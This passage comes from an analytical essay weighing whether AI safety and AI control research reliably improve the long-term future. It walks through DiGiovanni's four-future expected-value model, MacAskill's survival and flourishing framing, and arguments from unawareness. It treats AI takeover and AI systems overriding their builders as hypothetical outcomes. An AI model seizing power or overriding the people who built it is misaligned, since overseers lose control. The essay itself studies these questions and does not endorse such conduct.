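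How much weight suffering needs before the verdict changes depends on how much of it each future contains. Suppose the human future contains 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while the AI future contains 1 unit of happiness and 0.5 of suffering. If each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, human control is better by

(10 − w) − (1 − 0.5w) = 9 − 0.5w

This is positive as long as w is below 18. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates the weight at around 4 to 10 after allowing for uncertainty between moral views, so he would favour human control on these numbers. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would favour the AI future. But if the AI future contained 2 units of suffering, human control would be better at any weight. For a strongly suffering-focused person, the choice therefore depends only on which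 future contains more suffering.

AI safety work that almost succeeds could lead to a worse future than work that fails completely. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to create human-like minds except as tools. An AI system that has nearly learned human values might create such minds in large numbers and treat them badly, and a programming error that reversed its goals could be worse still. Rivals could also threaten to harm people in order to pressure an AI system that cares about them. These dangers apply mainly to attempts to give AI the full range of human values. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by building systems that carry out limited tasks under supervision, and by checking for errors that would reverse a system's goals. So someone who prioritises reducing suffering has more reason to support some kinds of AI safety work than others, and may have to judge each project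 separately.

### If creating happy people doesn't count

Many people believe that there is a strong reason not to create a miserable person, but no reason to create a happy person just because they would be happy. Philosophers call this the Procreation Asymmetry. If we apply it to the far future, miserable lives seem to count against human survival while happy lives count for nothing, so survival would look bad even if happy lives greatly outnumbered miserable ones. The philosopher David Benatar uses a related argument to reach a more extreme conclusion, that it would be better if there were no more people or any other conscious life.

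Mogensen argues in a separate working paper that the Asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. Someone who disagrees could still support preventing AI takeover. If both futures contain miserable lives, the human one is better when it contains fewer, even if its happy lives count for nothing.

However, the Asymmetry weakens another defence of AI safety work. Greaves and MacAskill argued that safety work can improve the lives in a future that will be heavily populated in any case. But the digital minds an AI system would create are different individuals from the people who would live under human control, so replacing a dull life with a wonderful one would not make anybody's life go better. That replacement is no improvement on a view that values happiness only when it benefits a particular person who will exist anyway.

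Almost every moral view gives some weight to the people alive today whom an AI catastrophe could kill. A participant in *Discussion Thread* adds that many of them want their families or cultures to continue, so extinction would also frustrate their wishes. These are good reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but they concern billions of people, and the number of miserable lives at stake in space may be astronomically larger. These reasons can therefore settle whether prevention is better only under bracketing.

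### Could AI successors be as valuable as human descendants?

Another challenge accepts that a flourishing future would be wonderful but denies that humans must control it. Digital minds may be conscious. Mogensen notes that they could be easy to copy and capable of experiences that biological minds can't have, and so might make history extremely good or extremely bad. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

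This challenge conflates the welfare of AI systems with the quality of their values. Happy AI rulers might treat the minds they use as tools with the same indifference that many humans show to farmed animals. An AI system with no experiences could, in principle, look after others very well. For AI takeover to be as good as human control, the AI civilisation has to be good for all the conscious beings in it, not just able to contain them.

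Human control also doesn't rule out AI successors. People who remained in charge could study which digital minds are conscious and what makes their lives go well, and then create such minds deliberately. After a takeover, whichever system happened to seize power would control the future, and its willingness to override the people who built it would be a bad sign about its character. This difference is probably the best reason to expect human control to be better on average.

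AI takeover would be better on some credence functions that remain admissible. Humans might learn that digital minds suffer and exploit them anyway, while AI systems might care more about minds like their own. An AI-run future would reverse the sign of the ten-to-one case even if it were only nearly as good as benevolent human control. Defending risk reduction as robustly positive therefore requires confidence that AI successors would be worse by a reasonable margin, not just the belief that they would probably be worse.

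### How good would a surviving future be?

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, MacAskill argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. He thinks only a narrow range of futures would be truly great, and that future people are unlikely to reach one. They might build a society free of today's obvious faults and never notice how much better it could have been.

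He expresses the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a fraction of the best feasible future. His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, so the problem of imperfect futures is 36 times as large in scale. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

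MacAskill claims only that improving Flourishing is about as important as preventing catastrophes. He regards the difficulty of improving Flourishing as the best objection to his argument.

His argument mainly affects the size of the benefit from AI safety work. If a surviving future is worth 10 instead of 100, and an AI catastrophe is worth 0, preventing the catastrophe still does a tenth as much good. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines a failure to survive as anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value, so the model can't be used to test whether preventing a catastrophe does good or harm. The essays also include relatively little discussion of futures that are worse than nothing.

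A low estimate of Flourishing does make the sign easier to reverse, though. If human control is worth only 10, an AI civilisation can match it by achieving a tenth of what is possible. Side effects also matter more. Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and has side effects worth −0.2. The lower risk is worth 1 if the human future is worth 100, but only 0.1 if the human future is worth 10, in which case the project does harm overall.

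The futures that safety work rescues may also be worse than the average surviving future. MacAskill credits Philip Trammell with observing that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. If surviving futures are worth 10 on average but the rescued ones are worth 5, safety work does half as much good as it would if the rescued futures were average. Leaving aside side effects, the work is harmful only if the rescued futures are worth less than what the AI systems would have created.

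## What does a model of all these effects show?

A safety project might make an AI takeover less likely but also speed up AI, help a tyrant or contribute to a war. The futures it makes possible might be better or worse than the ones it prevents. In 2025, DiGiovanni combined these possibilities in a small model and applied it to AI control, which is safety research that aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. The model compares working on AI control with a default of living an ordinary life and working on something else.

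### Four futures and one sum

The model assumes that a lock-in may come soon, and that the value of the work depends mainly on how it changes the probabilities of four futures:

- *Rogue AI:* AI systems that have disempowered humans lock in their values and then settle space.
- *Benevolent humans:* relatively benevolent humans lock in their values and then settle space.
- *Malevolent humans:* relatively malevolent humans do the same.
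- *Other:* anything else happens. This covers outcomes that people can describe, such as the destruction of civilisation or the settlement of space before any lock-in, as well as those nobody has thought of.

Let R, B, M and O be the values of these four futures, in that order, and let r, b, m and o be the amounts by which AI control changes their probabilities. The work then changes expected value by

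r · R + b · B + m · M + o · O

Since the four probabilities must add up to 1, the changes must add up to zero, so m = −(r + b + o). The ten-to-one case had the same constraint but no "other" future, so any probability taken from rogue AI had to go to one group of humans or the other.

DiGiovanni gives a range for each quantity except m, which is the remainder.

| | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Other |
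|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.005 to 0.01 | Remainder | −0.021 to 0.026 |
| Value of the future | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The value of the rogue AI future runs from 0 to 1 by definition, which sets the units for the other values. DiGiovanni says the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and he thinks nobody has good grounds for narrower ranges. The probability ranges reflect worries such as acceleration, complacency and war, and the value ranges reflect doubts about how humans and AI systems would each use their power.

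Two percentage points would be an enormous effect for one person or project, but scaling all four changes down by the same factor wouldn't affect the sign of the result.

### Six calculations

DiGiovanni picks six sets of numbers from these ranges and arranges them in three pairs. The table adds the change in the probability of malevolent control, which his own table leaves out.

| Case | r | b | m | o | R | B | M | O | Total |
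|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent future very good | −0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent future poor | −0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| Rogue AI less likely | −0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | −0.0100 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Rogue AI more likely | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | −0.0200 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
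| Rescued futures all benevolent | −0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Rescued futures mostly "other" | −0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 | 0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In the top row, for example, the four terms are −0.0140 for rogue AI, +0.0200 for benevolent humans, −0.0002 for malevolent humans and 0 for "other". They add up to +0.0058.

**The value of benevolent control.** The top two rows differ only in the value of the benevolent future. Lowering it from 2.0 to 0.2 reduces the total by 0.018 and turns a gain into a loss. This is a failure of outcome robustness, because the work reduces the probability of rogue AI by the same two percentage points in both rows.

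**The effect on rogue AI.** In the middle pair, the work lowers the probability of rogue AI by half a percentage point in one row and raises it by the same amount in the other. This is a failure of implementation robustness. The rogue AI future has a value of 0 here, so its own term is zero in both rows. The total is still 0.005 lower in the row where rogue AI becomes more likely, because the one-percentage-point difference between the rows comes out of "other" futures worth 0.5. If "other" futures were also worth 0, the total would be +0.0055 in both rows, and making rogue AI more likely would not change it.

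With everything else in this pair fixed, the total is −0.002 − 0.5r, where r is the change in the probability of rogue AI. The work therefore does good only if it lowers that probability by more than 0.4 percentage points. If it left that probability unchanged, it would still move 1.5 points out of "other" futures. One point would go to benevolent humans, for a gain of 0.001, and half a point to malevolent humans, for a loss of 0.003, leaving a net loss of 0.002.

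In the bottom pair of rows, the work lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.2 percentage points each time. All of that probability goes to benevolent humans in one row, but only a fifth does in the other. The rest goes to "other" futures worth −0.2, and this side effect outweighs the gain. The net effect is positive only if more than 37.5% of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans.

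This last reversal is fragile. If "other" futures were worth 0 instead of −0.2, the total would be +0.00004 instead of negative. The total is negative only if these futures are worse than nothing on average, with a value below −0.025.

### Why the benevolent future has to be so good

In the top pair, the benevolent future has to be worth much more than the rogue AI future before the work does any good. Putting the other numbers into the sum and leaving B unknown gives

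(−0.020 × 0.7) + 0.010B + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = 0.010B − 0.0142

This is zero when B is 1.42. The sign doesn't depend on whether benevolent human control is better or worse than rogue AI, although DiGiovanni presents the pair as a test of that question. If a benevolent future were worth 1.4 and a rogue AI future 0.7, the benevolent future would be twice as good, but the work would still do slight harm.

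The threshold is high because nearly half (45%) of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to "other" futures, which are worth nothing. The work takes two percentage points from rogue AI, a future worth 0.7, and so loses 0.014 in expected value. Only one of those points goes to benevolent humans, while 0.9 go to "other" futures and 0.1 goes to malevolent humans. The gain from the one benevolent point has to make up for the whole loss. If both points had gone to benevolent humans, B would only have had to exceed 0.7.

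The ranges rule out that more favourable split. The probability of rogue AI can fall by as much as 0.02, but the probability of benevolent control can rise by at most 0.01. If the work achieves the largest reduction, at least half of that probability must therefore go to other outcomes. This fits awkwardly with DiGiovanni's remark that benevolent control would plausibly replace a takeover that the work prevented. Someone who takes that remark seriously could reasonably ask for a limit above 0.01.

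The threshold also depends heavily on how good the "other" futures are. With the remaining numbers in the top pair fixed, the work does good when B is greater than 1.42 − 0.9 · O.

| Value of "other" futures | Benevolent future must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.7 (the same as rogue AI) | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 |

In the bottom row, the threshold is below the lowest value the model allows for a benevolent future, so the work does good wherever B falls in its range. In this part of the model, the value of the "other" futures matters just as much as whether human control is better than AI control, which has been the main dispute about outcome robustness. The value of the "other" futures is also the quantity people know least about.

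### Averaging gives both answers

DiGiovanni warns against averaging the three gains and three losses, because an average would hide the fact that nobody knows how to weigh the cases against one another.

The numbers support the warning. The six totals average about −0.0016, so a person who weighted the rows equally would decide against AI control. If the person instead used the midpoint of every range, the probability of rogue AI would fall by 0.005, the probabilities of benevolent control and of "other" futures would each rise by 0.0025, and the probability of malevolent control would not change. The total would then be about +0.0019, in favour of the work.

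The midpoints are a better summary than the six rows, which DiGiovanni chose to illustrate particular failures, not to represent the ranges. But the midpoints depend on the endpoints, which are arbitrary. If the highest value for "other" futures were −0.2 instead of 1.5, so that all of them were slightly worse than nothing, the total at the midpoints would fall to −0.00025. Someone who believes in precise credences could accept this sensitivity and still act on the best guess, but someone whose representor includes all of these functions has no best guess and must treat AI control and the default as incomparable.

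### An illustration, not a proof

A model whose inputs range from helpful to harmful will usually produce outputs that do too. This model allows the effect on rogue AI to be good or bad, the benevolent future to be better or worse than the rogue one, and the effect on "other" futures to go either way, so it is unsurprising that the total can be positive or negative. The calculation shows what these guesses imply, but it is not evidence that they are reasonable.

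A more optimistic person could use the same formula and get the opposite verdict. Suppose that AI control lowers the probability of rogue AI by one to two percentage points, and that all of that probability shifts to a future controlled by benevolent humans. If the rogue future is worth between 0 and 0.3 and the benevolent one between 0.5 and 2, the total runs from +0.002 to +0.04, so the work is robustly positive. Choosing between these guesses and DiGiovanni's requires an argument about the ranges, which the formula doesn't provide.

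*Cluelessness*, a 2026 restatement of DiGiovanni's argument (not Greaves's paper with the same main title), presents the model in roughly this way, as a "specific formal example" that supports separate arguments for severe imprecision. Those arguments concern how little anyone can infer about possibilities they haven't considered, and the model can't replace them if they fail.

The model does illustrate well that one kind of doubt can be enough to make the sign of the work's effect indefinite. Each pair varies only one kind, and the result flips each time. The work can do harm even when benevolent control is clearly better than rogue AI, as in the middle and bottom pairs, and even when the work always makes rogue AI less likely, as in the top and bottom pairs.

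Maximality also makes verdicts depend heavily on extreme values. The total in the bottom row is slightly negative only if "other" futures are at or near the bottom of their range. If that lower limit were 0, the bottom pair would no longer flip, although the other two pairs still would. DiGiovanni defends arbitrary endpoints on the grounds that a single number would be even more arbitrary, but this doesn't explain why a verdict should depend on −0.2 being admissible when −0.02 would have reversed it.

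The model also assumes that AI control doesn't appreciably change how good each future is. If benevolent control has a probability of 30% and the work makes that future better by 0.01, perhaps because people learn to supervise AI systems without mistreating them, the total rises by 0.003, which is enough to turn the bottom row positive. An equally small change for the worse would turn the +0.0005 and +0.0010 rows negative. Including such effects would make the model more realistic, but without good evidence about their direction, it would also widen the range of totals.

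### Do all the combinations make sense?

A more specific criticism is that the model treats its ranges as independent, which DiGiovanni adopts as a simplifying assumption. Any value for one future can go with any value for another, and any list of values can go with any admissible set of probability changes. This makes the calculation easy but admits combinations that perhaps nobody would believe on reflection.

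The values of the benevolent and rogue futures probably depend on some of the same unknown facts. If digital minds can't have good experiences, a future full of them will be worth little whether humans or AI systems run it, but if they can, both futures may be worth a lot. The second row of the model combines a benevolent future worth 0.2 with a rogue future worth 0.7, although a person who learned that the benevolent future was worth only 0.2 might conclude that the rogue future was worth little too.

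A simple example shows how much this can matter. Take the case in which AI control moves 0.2 percentage points from rogue AI to benevolent humans and does nothing else. The total is then

0.002 · (B − R)

If B and R can vary independently, the total ranges from −0.0016 in the worst case (B at 0.2, R at 1) to +0.004 in the best case (B at 2, R at 0), so it could be negative or positive.

Now suppose the person isn't sure how good either future would be but is sure that the benevolent one would be better by at least 0.1. Then B is at least R + 0.1 and the total is at least +0.0002, so the work is robustly positive. Both ranges are as wide as before, with the rogue future worth anything from 0 to 1 and the benevolent one anything from 0.2 to 2. The constraint only rules out pairing a good rogue future with a poor benevolent one.

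The same constraint does less once the work has side effects. It removes only one of the three negative rows in DiGiovanni's table, the one with the poor benevolent future. In the other two, benevolent control is already better than rogue AI by at least 0.5, so something else causes the harm. Even with the probabilities from the top pair, a gap of 0.1 isn't enough to make the total positive. If the rogue future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent one 0.8, the total is −0.0062, because so much probability still goes to worthless "other" futures.

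A definite sign there requires stronger assumptions. It would be enough to assume that the benevolent future is better than the rogue one by at least 0.2, and that "other" futures are never worse than the rogue one. The total would then be at least +0.0005, even with the worst value for malevolent control. But "other" futures include the destruction of civilisation, so anyone who thinks a rogue AI future might be fairly good would find the second assumption hard to defend.

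Letting the changes in probability vary independently could cause another problem. The model sets no separate limit on how much the work changes the probability of malevolent control. If every combination of values from the three stated ranges were allowed, that change could be anything from −4.6 to +4.6 percentage points, more than twice the largest effect on rogue AI. Nobody has argued that AI control research could change the probability of malevolent control that much.

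The extreme totals would then be strange. The largest gain, +0.092, would come from work that made rogue AI one percentage point *more* likely while sharply reducing the chance of malevolent control. The largest loss, −0.0845, would come from work that cut the probability of rogue AI by the full two points. DiGiovanni's six rows avoid these extremes because they change the probability of malevolent control by no more than half a point. A serious version of the model should still specify which combinations of changes it allows, instead of listing separate ranges and calculating the remainder from them.

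### Who has to justify the constraint?

DiGiovanni holds that estimates of two strategies should be so imprecise that the strategies are incomparable, unless someone can argue for further constraints on their relative value. He groups many different outcomes under "other" to keep the model manageable, and he welcomes attempts to show that a more detailed breakdown would allow a comparison.

Anyone who claims that AI safety work is robustly positive should be able to say why they exclude the combination of a poor benevolent future and a good rogue one, because the claim covers every credence function in the representor. They can point out that both values depend on the same facts about digital minds. This supports the view that the values tend to move together, but it doesn't guarantee that human control is always better. On some credence functions, humans exploit digital minds that AI systems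 would have treated well, so the defender still has to explain why those functions are unreasonable.

The critic has to defend an assumption too, namely that the numbers can vary independently. To show that a particular combination belongs in the representor, the critic should be able to describe a situation in which all its numbers are true at once, and not only show that each falls within its own range. This is easy for the second row, where humans gain control, reflect badly on their values and waste a future that AI systems would have used tolerably well. It is much harder for a combination in which research on AI control lowers the chance of rogue AI by two points but raises the chance of malevolent rule by 4.6.

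*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a competition essay, raises the related objection that there is no clear line between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it so coarsely that one should suspend judgement. If nobody can say where the line falls, a defender may ask why the burden should be heavier for AI safety than for ordinary choices, which also involve vague estimates.

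In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni offers a test for where to draw the line. A person should suspend judgement if the verdict depends on details that they could only fill in arbitrarily. With the probabilities in the top pair, the work is harmful if the benevolent future is worth 1.3 and beneficial if it is worth 1.5. Hardly anyone could give a reason for choosing one value over the other, so almost everyone should suspend judgement under this test. In the simpler case where probability moves only from rogue AI to benevolent humans, the work is beneficial whatever the exact values are, as long as the benevolent future is better. Anyone who can defend that ranking doesn't need to suspend judgement in this case.

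The test therefore favours projects that have few side effects and whose sign depends on a ranking, not on exact amounts. *Cluelessness* acknowledges arguments by some people that mainstream work on existential risk remains the best choice even after accounting for more exotic considerations, but asks for much more careful versions of them. A defender using this model would need to specify where the rescued probability goes and how the values of the four futures are related. The "other" future would be the hardest part, because it is hard to rank against rogue AI without knowing what most of it contains.

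## Do unforeseen considerations leave the sign undetermined?

The hardest quantity to estimate in DiGiovanni's model was the value of the "other" future, which includes everything that nobody has thought of. Such possibilities are also the basis of a much broader argument that impartial altruists can't justify preferring any act to any other. If that argument succeeds, AI safety work is incomparable with its default, and so is everything else people do for the good of the world as a whole.

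The philosopher Joe Roussos raised this problem for longtermists in a 2021 workshop talk. The known effects of an act may conflict, and people are probably unaware of the effects that matter most in the long run. When the sign of an act depends on these unknown effects, the unawareness is *determinative*. Unforeseen effects hardly matter to someone choosing whether to buy a present for an old friend, but they may matter more than any foreseeable effect to someone funding AI safety research for the sake of the far future.

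### Three premises

In June 2026, *Cluelessness* restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion. Under the normative premise, a person who prefers one act to another on impartial grounds needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give the preferred act the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act seems good or fits a sensible rule of thumb. But the person doesn't have to know what value their idealised self would assign. For example, someone with exactly as much reason to expect a value of 5 as −5, and likewise for every other number, should expect zero.

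To meet the standard, a researcher who builds tests for deception in AI models, for example, needs reason to expect that the tests do more good than harm after an ideal reasoner has counted their effects on competition between companies, who holds power and what happens in space. The argument that deception is dangerous and tests catch it isn't enough.

According to the conceptual premise, people with a very coarse understanding of two acts should treat them as incomparable, because they have no argument that the ideal reasoner would rank one above the other or call them equal. This rules out assigning exact expected values to such acts and always settling on a best guess, even one without numbers.

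The hypothesis "misaligned AI takes over", for example, is coarse because it covers outcomes that can differ in value. DiGiovanni gives two versions, one in which the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of that space. One probability function may give the first version a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, while another reverses the weights. If, for illustration, the paperclip version were worth 0 and the other 10, a takeover would have an expected value of 2 under the first function and 8 under the second. A human future worth 5 would then be better than a takeover under the first function but worse under the second.

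The empirical premise is that people's understanding of any two real acts is this coarse. The premise covers both outcomes they have never conceived of and outcomes they can describe only in outline, so the problem would remain even if they ignored the first kind.

So nobody has, on balance, an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. People still have reasons on each side, and other moral considerations, such as honesty or compassion, are unaffected. DiGiovanni thinks this conclusion probably holds for every pair of acts now open to anyone.

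Some philosophers, including Richard Yetter Chappell, treat such a sweeping conclusion as evidence against the premises, because they think some acts are obviously better for the world than others. *Cluelessness* replies that nobody can simply see which act has better total consequences, since that depends on weighing an enormous number of them. The intuition that it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone is very strong, but it concerns an outcome, so it gives much less support to the claim that a particular grant or campaign makes that outcome less likely without doing greater harm elsewhere.

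### The catch-all

The catch-all is the hypothesis that stands for every possibility a person hasn't thought of. Let K be the difference that AI safety work makes to expected value through the possibilities someone has considered, and U the difference it makes through the catch-all. The work is robustly positive if

K + U > 0

on every function in the representor. Suppose K runs from 2 to 6. If U runs from −1 to 1, the total is always at least 1, so the work is robustly positive. If U runs from −3 to 3 and any combination is possible, the total can be as low as −1, and the work is incomparable with the default. Being unsure about U is therefore not enough to leave the sign open. The possible harm from unimagined effects has to be at least as large as the smallest known gain.

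Greaves and MacAskill suggest treating unawareness like any other lack of information, by giving the catch-all a probability and a value and then proceeding as usual. DiGiovanni replies that any exact value for the catch-all would be arbitrary, because people can't specify the outcomes it contains the way they can under ordinary uncertainty.

People should be able to learn something about undiscovered considerations from new discoveries, but it is hard to say what. Suppose a researcher thinks the undiscovered considerations about AI control are equally likely to be good or bad on balance, then learns of a drawback they had never considered. Whether they should expect more drawbacks depends on how people come across drawbacks. The numbers below are invented.

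| How people find drawbacks | Chance of this discovery if the rest are bad on balance | The same if the rest are good on balance | New probability that the rest are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| They search fairly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| They find drawbacks whatever the truth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| They rarely notice drawbacks unless there are many | 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% |

DiGiovanni argues that any choice among such assumptions is arbitrary, because the considerations that occur to people are a biased sample. People who like to act may think of reasons why action helps, while the risk-averse may think of ways it could go wrong. Personal interests, chance conversations and the views of a movement's founders also influence what people notice. Someone who works in AI safety might overlook reasons to think the field is harmful, though a field that values clever objections might produce too many such reasons.

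Unforeseen considerations remain a problem even after dividing the future into an exhaustive list of categories. The categories could come from questions with two possible answers, such as whether alignment succeeds, whether one AI system or many become powerful, and whether lock-in is technically easy. Ten such questions produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains very different worlds, including some that nobody has imagined.

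### Verdicts that changed sign

The main evidence that U could be large is historical. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine medieval altruists who wanted to improve the far future. These altruists might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without suspecting how much good they could do by hastening the scientific revolution.

The development of AI is a more recent case. Before the alignment problem was widely known, an altruist could easily have favoured faster progress in AI, because new technology had mostly made people better off. The need for time to solve alignment then became a reason to favour slower progress. Some later analyses favoured faster progress again, on the grounds that it could reduce humanity's total exposure to catastrophic risks.

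The case for a national AI project has changed in a similar way. In 2024, many people who worried about AI risk became sympathetic to an American project that could outcompete China. But if China is unlikely to build advanced AI first anyway, the project might mainly make a coup easier.

Discoveries can also change which effects matter most. An altruist might begin with global poverty, then turn to farmed animals, then the far larger number of wild animals, then the still larger number of beings who may live in the far future. At each step, effects the altruist had ignored come to matter more than those that had guided their choices.

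In the July 2026 *AMA*, a questioner asked for the clearest example of a reversal, in which people who were confident that something was good learned of a new consideration and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. Someone might think these clearly good until they realise that people may replace beef with chicken or fish, and that many more of these animals are needed for the same amount of meat. He admitted that such clear cases are harder to find in work on the far future, where sensible people were never very confident.

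DiGiovanni also thought the standard was too strict. Suppose people are very unsure about a project but think it's good on balance, and then a new consideration makes them think it's bad on balance. Their first verdict wasn't robust to what they didn't know, even though they had always admitted they were very unsure.

The questioner was not persuaded. He remembered hearing years earlier about the replacement of beef. In his experience, effective altruists used to talk often about finding a crucial new consideration, but now mostly refine ideas they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni replied, as he had about early campaigns on AI risk, that people had known of the dangers only in outline.

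That reply protects the argument, but it means almost any misjudged risk could count as a case of coarse awareness, since people have usually heard of the general danger. The examples also come from a search for reversals, so they are weak evidence of how often reversals happen. To estimate the rate, someone would have to collect a large set of early verdicts, including those that held up, and count how many changed sign.

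Another participant in the *AMA* thought that effective altruism was too young to provide the relevant evidence, and that a better test would be to look at what people attempted a thousand years ago. They gave the example of alchemists who discovered gunpowder while seeking eternal life, with no idea what it would do to warfare. The questioner answered that research on historical persistence generally finds weaker long-run effects than people imagine, and that even a strong historical record would be more relevant to broad aims, such as speeding up technology, than to a narrow safety project with a few known side effects.

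### Do unknown effects cancel out?

A natural reply is that people have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, so they should expect them to cancel out. MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have both reasoned this way. On this view, U in the formula is zero on every function, and only K matters.

DiGiovanni objects that people do have information about the catch-all, but that it is ambiguous. A newly discovered drawback is a reason to expect others and also a reason to suspect that people look too hard for drawbacks. These reasons need not have equal weight, so even if the catch-all were perfectly balanced before the discovery, it would be unlikely to stay balanced.

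A commenter on *Cluelessness* replied that this is good news. If discoveries show which way people's estimates are biased, people can correct the estimates and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't determine how large the correction should be, which doesn't show that no correction is needed.

His objection refutes the claim that symmetry always holds, but it doesn't by itself show that credences should be imprecise. A precise Bayesian can expect the unknown effects to cancel today, learn of a drawback tomorrow and move to a small negative estimate. To show that the estimate should be a wide interval, the critic also needs the claim that any exact correction would be arbitrary. That claim is part of the conceptual premise.

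Another exchange in the *AMA* concerned whether to treat the catch-all like a coin drawn from an urn that holds coins with every degree of bias. For each coin that favours grey, the urn contains another that favours black equally, so a person who draws one coin should give grey a probability of exactly one half, however little they know about that coin. DiGiovanni accepted this verdict about the urn but replied that people can have general reasons to doubt that a set of hypotheses is symmetric, even if they can't name any of its members. The way people discover considerations provides such reasons.

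The questioner then asked whether the resulting spread should be limited by how much those biases could plausibly matter. This is a better challenge than insisting on perfect cancellation, because a defender of AI safety work needs only a limit on how negative U could be, and U doesn't have to be zero.

### Are known considerations a fair guide?

Someone might treat the considerations they know of as a sample of all those that exist, much as pollsters use a sample of voters to predict an election. If most of the known considerations favour a safety project, then most of the unknown ones probably do too, and U is likely to have the same sign as K.

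This works for polls because pollsters can choose people at random or correct for known biases, but nobody has drawn considerations about AI at random. A defender may answer that we should assume no bias on average if we have no evidence about which way the sample is biased. DiGiovanni rejects this for the same reason he rejects cancellation, which is that there are arguments for bias in each direction and no clear way to weigh them.

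The number of known objections helps the defender a little. AI safety researchers have publicly argued that their own field speeds up AI, helps tyrants and provokes rivals, so they have evidently not looked only for considerations in its favour. This makes a large bias in favour of the work less likely, but it doesn't show how much weight to give any considerations they missed.

Past successes might provide better evidence than a list of arguments. The researcher Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knew almost nothing about the next two centuries. Promoting peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would probably still have been among the best things to do, so perhaps promoting them is among the best things to do now.

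The counterargument is that those policies succeeded for reasons that may not apply to the whole future. Over two centuries on Earth, human welfare depended mainly on familiar social and economic forces, not on which AI systems settled space or how they treated other civilisations. Past success is some evidence for similar policies, but it is too weak to settle the comparison when much larger considerations leave it open.

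A history of successful safety engineering gives some reason to think that careful people can reduce an accident risk, so it supports implementation robustness for AI safety work. It provides almost no evidence about the other robustness condition, which depends on whether a human future in space would be better than an AI-run one.

### Are simple arguments more reliable?

If each step in a five-step argument has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is only a 59% chance that all five are right. So perhaps people should trust the simple case that safety research makes AI safer and give little weight to long chains of speculation about how it might backfire.

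Complicated arguments may be individually weak but collectively important. Suppose a simple argument has a 90% chance of being right and predicts a benefit of 10, for an expected benefit of 9, while 100 complicated arguments each have a 1% chance of being right and predict an effect somewhere between −20 and 20. Together, the complicated arguments could change the expected benefit by anything from −20 to 20, putting it anywhere from −11 to 29. To ignore them, a person needs a reason to think that they roughly balance or that their combined probability is very low.

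A competition entry from August 2026, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, tries to provide such a reason. It begins with a gambler with no memories who sees 99 red balls drawn from a box of 100, each of which is either red or blue. If the gambler favours simple hypotheses, they should be more than 99% confident that the last ball is red. If they start by treating every arrangement of colours as equally likely, they should still be only 50% confident, because the first 99 balls then carry no information about the last. The essay argues that the gambler may choose the first approach on practical grounds, since only that approach lets them learn anything.

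It then makes a similar choice about altruistic decisions. Before looking at the evidence, a person should assume that the difference in value between two acts is usually small, on the scale of what one individual might experience. Strong evidence can overturn this assumption, but a speculative argument for an enormous effect barely weakens it.

The simplest version of this idea uses bell curves. A person should multiply an argument's estimate by

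(prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1. If a study of bed nets yields an estimated benefit of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, the adjusted estimate is 0.8. If an argument about the far future yields an estimated benefit of one million with a standard error of one million, the adjusted estimate is about one millionth. The adjustment shrinks the speculative estimate almost to zero whether it is positive or negative.

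This defends the case for bed nets against objections about unforeseen effects much better than it defends the case for AI safety work. The longtermist case for safety work also relies on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and its estimates are very sensitive to uncertain inputs. Anyone who consistently discounted such arguments would discount the case for safety work as well as the objections to it. The essay makes an exception for voting, where people can estimate both the small chance of deciding an election and the size of the effect. A safety project would need similarly good evidence that it changes the risk of catastrophe.

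A practical assumption made because we want to be able to decide doesn't satisfy the normative premise, which requires a reason to expect better consequences. The essay openly rejects that premise, so it offers a different standard for choosing and doesn't show that safety work meets DiGiovanni's.

### If people can choose a sandwich, why not a safety project?

People are unaware of many things in ordinary life, too. Nobody has considered every way a sandwich could be deadly, but eating one is still reasonable. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people can't precisely model even fairly simple real-world decisions, yet presumably aren't clueless about them. So why should they be clueless about the impartial good?

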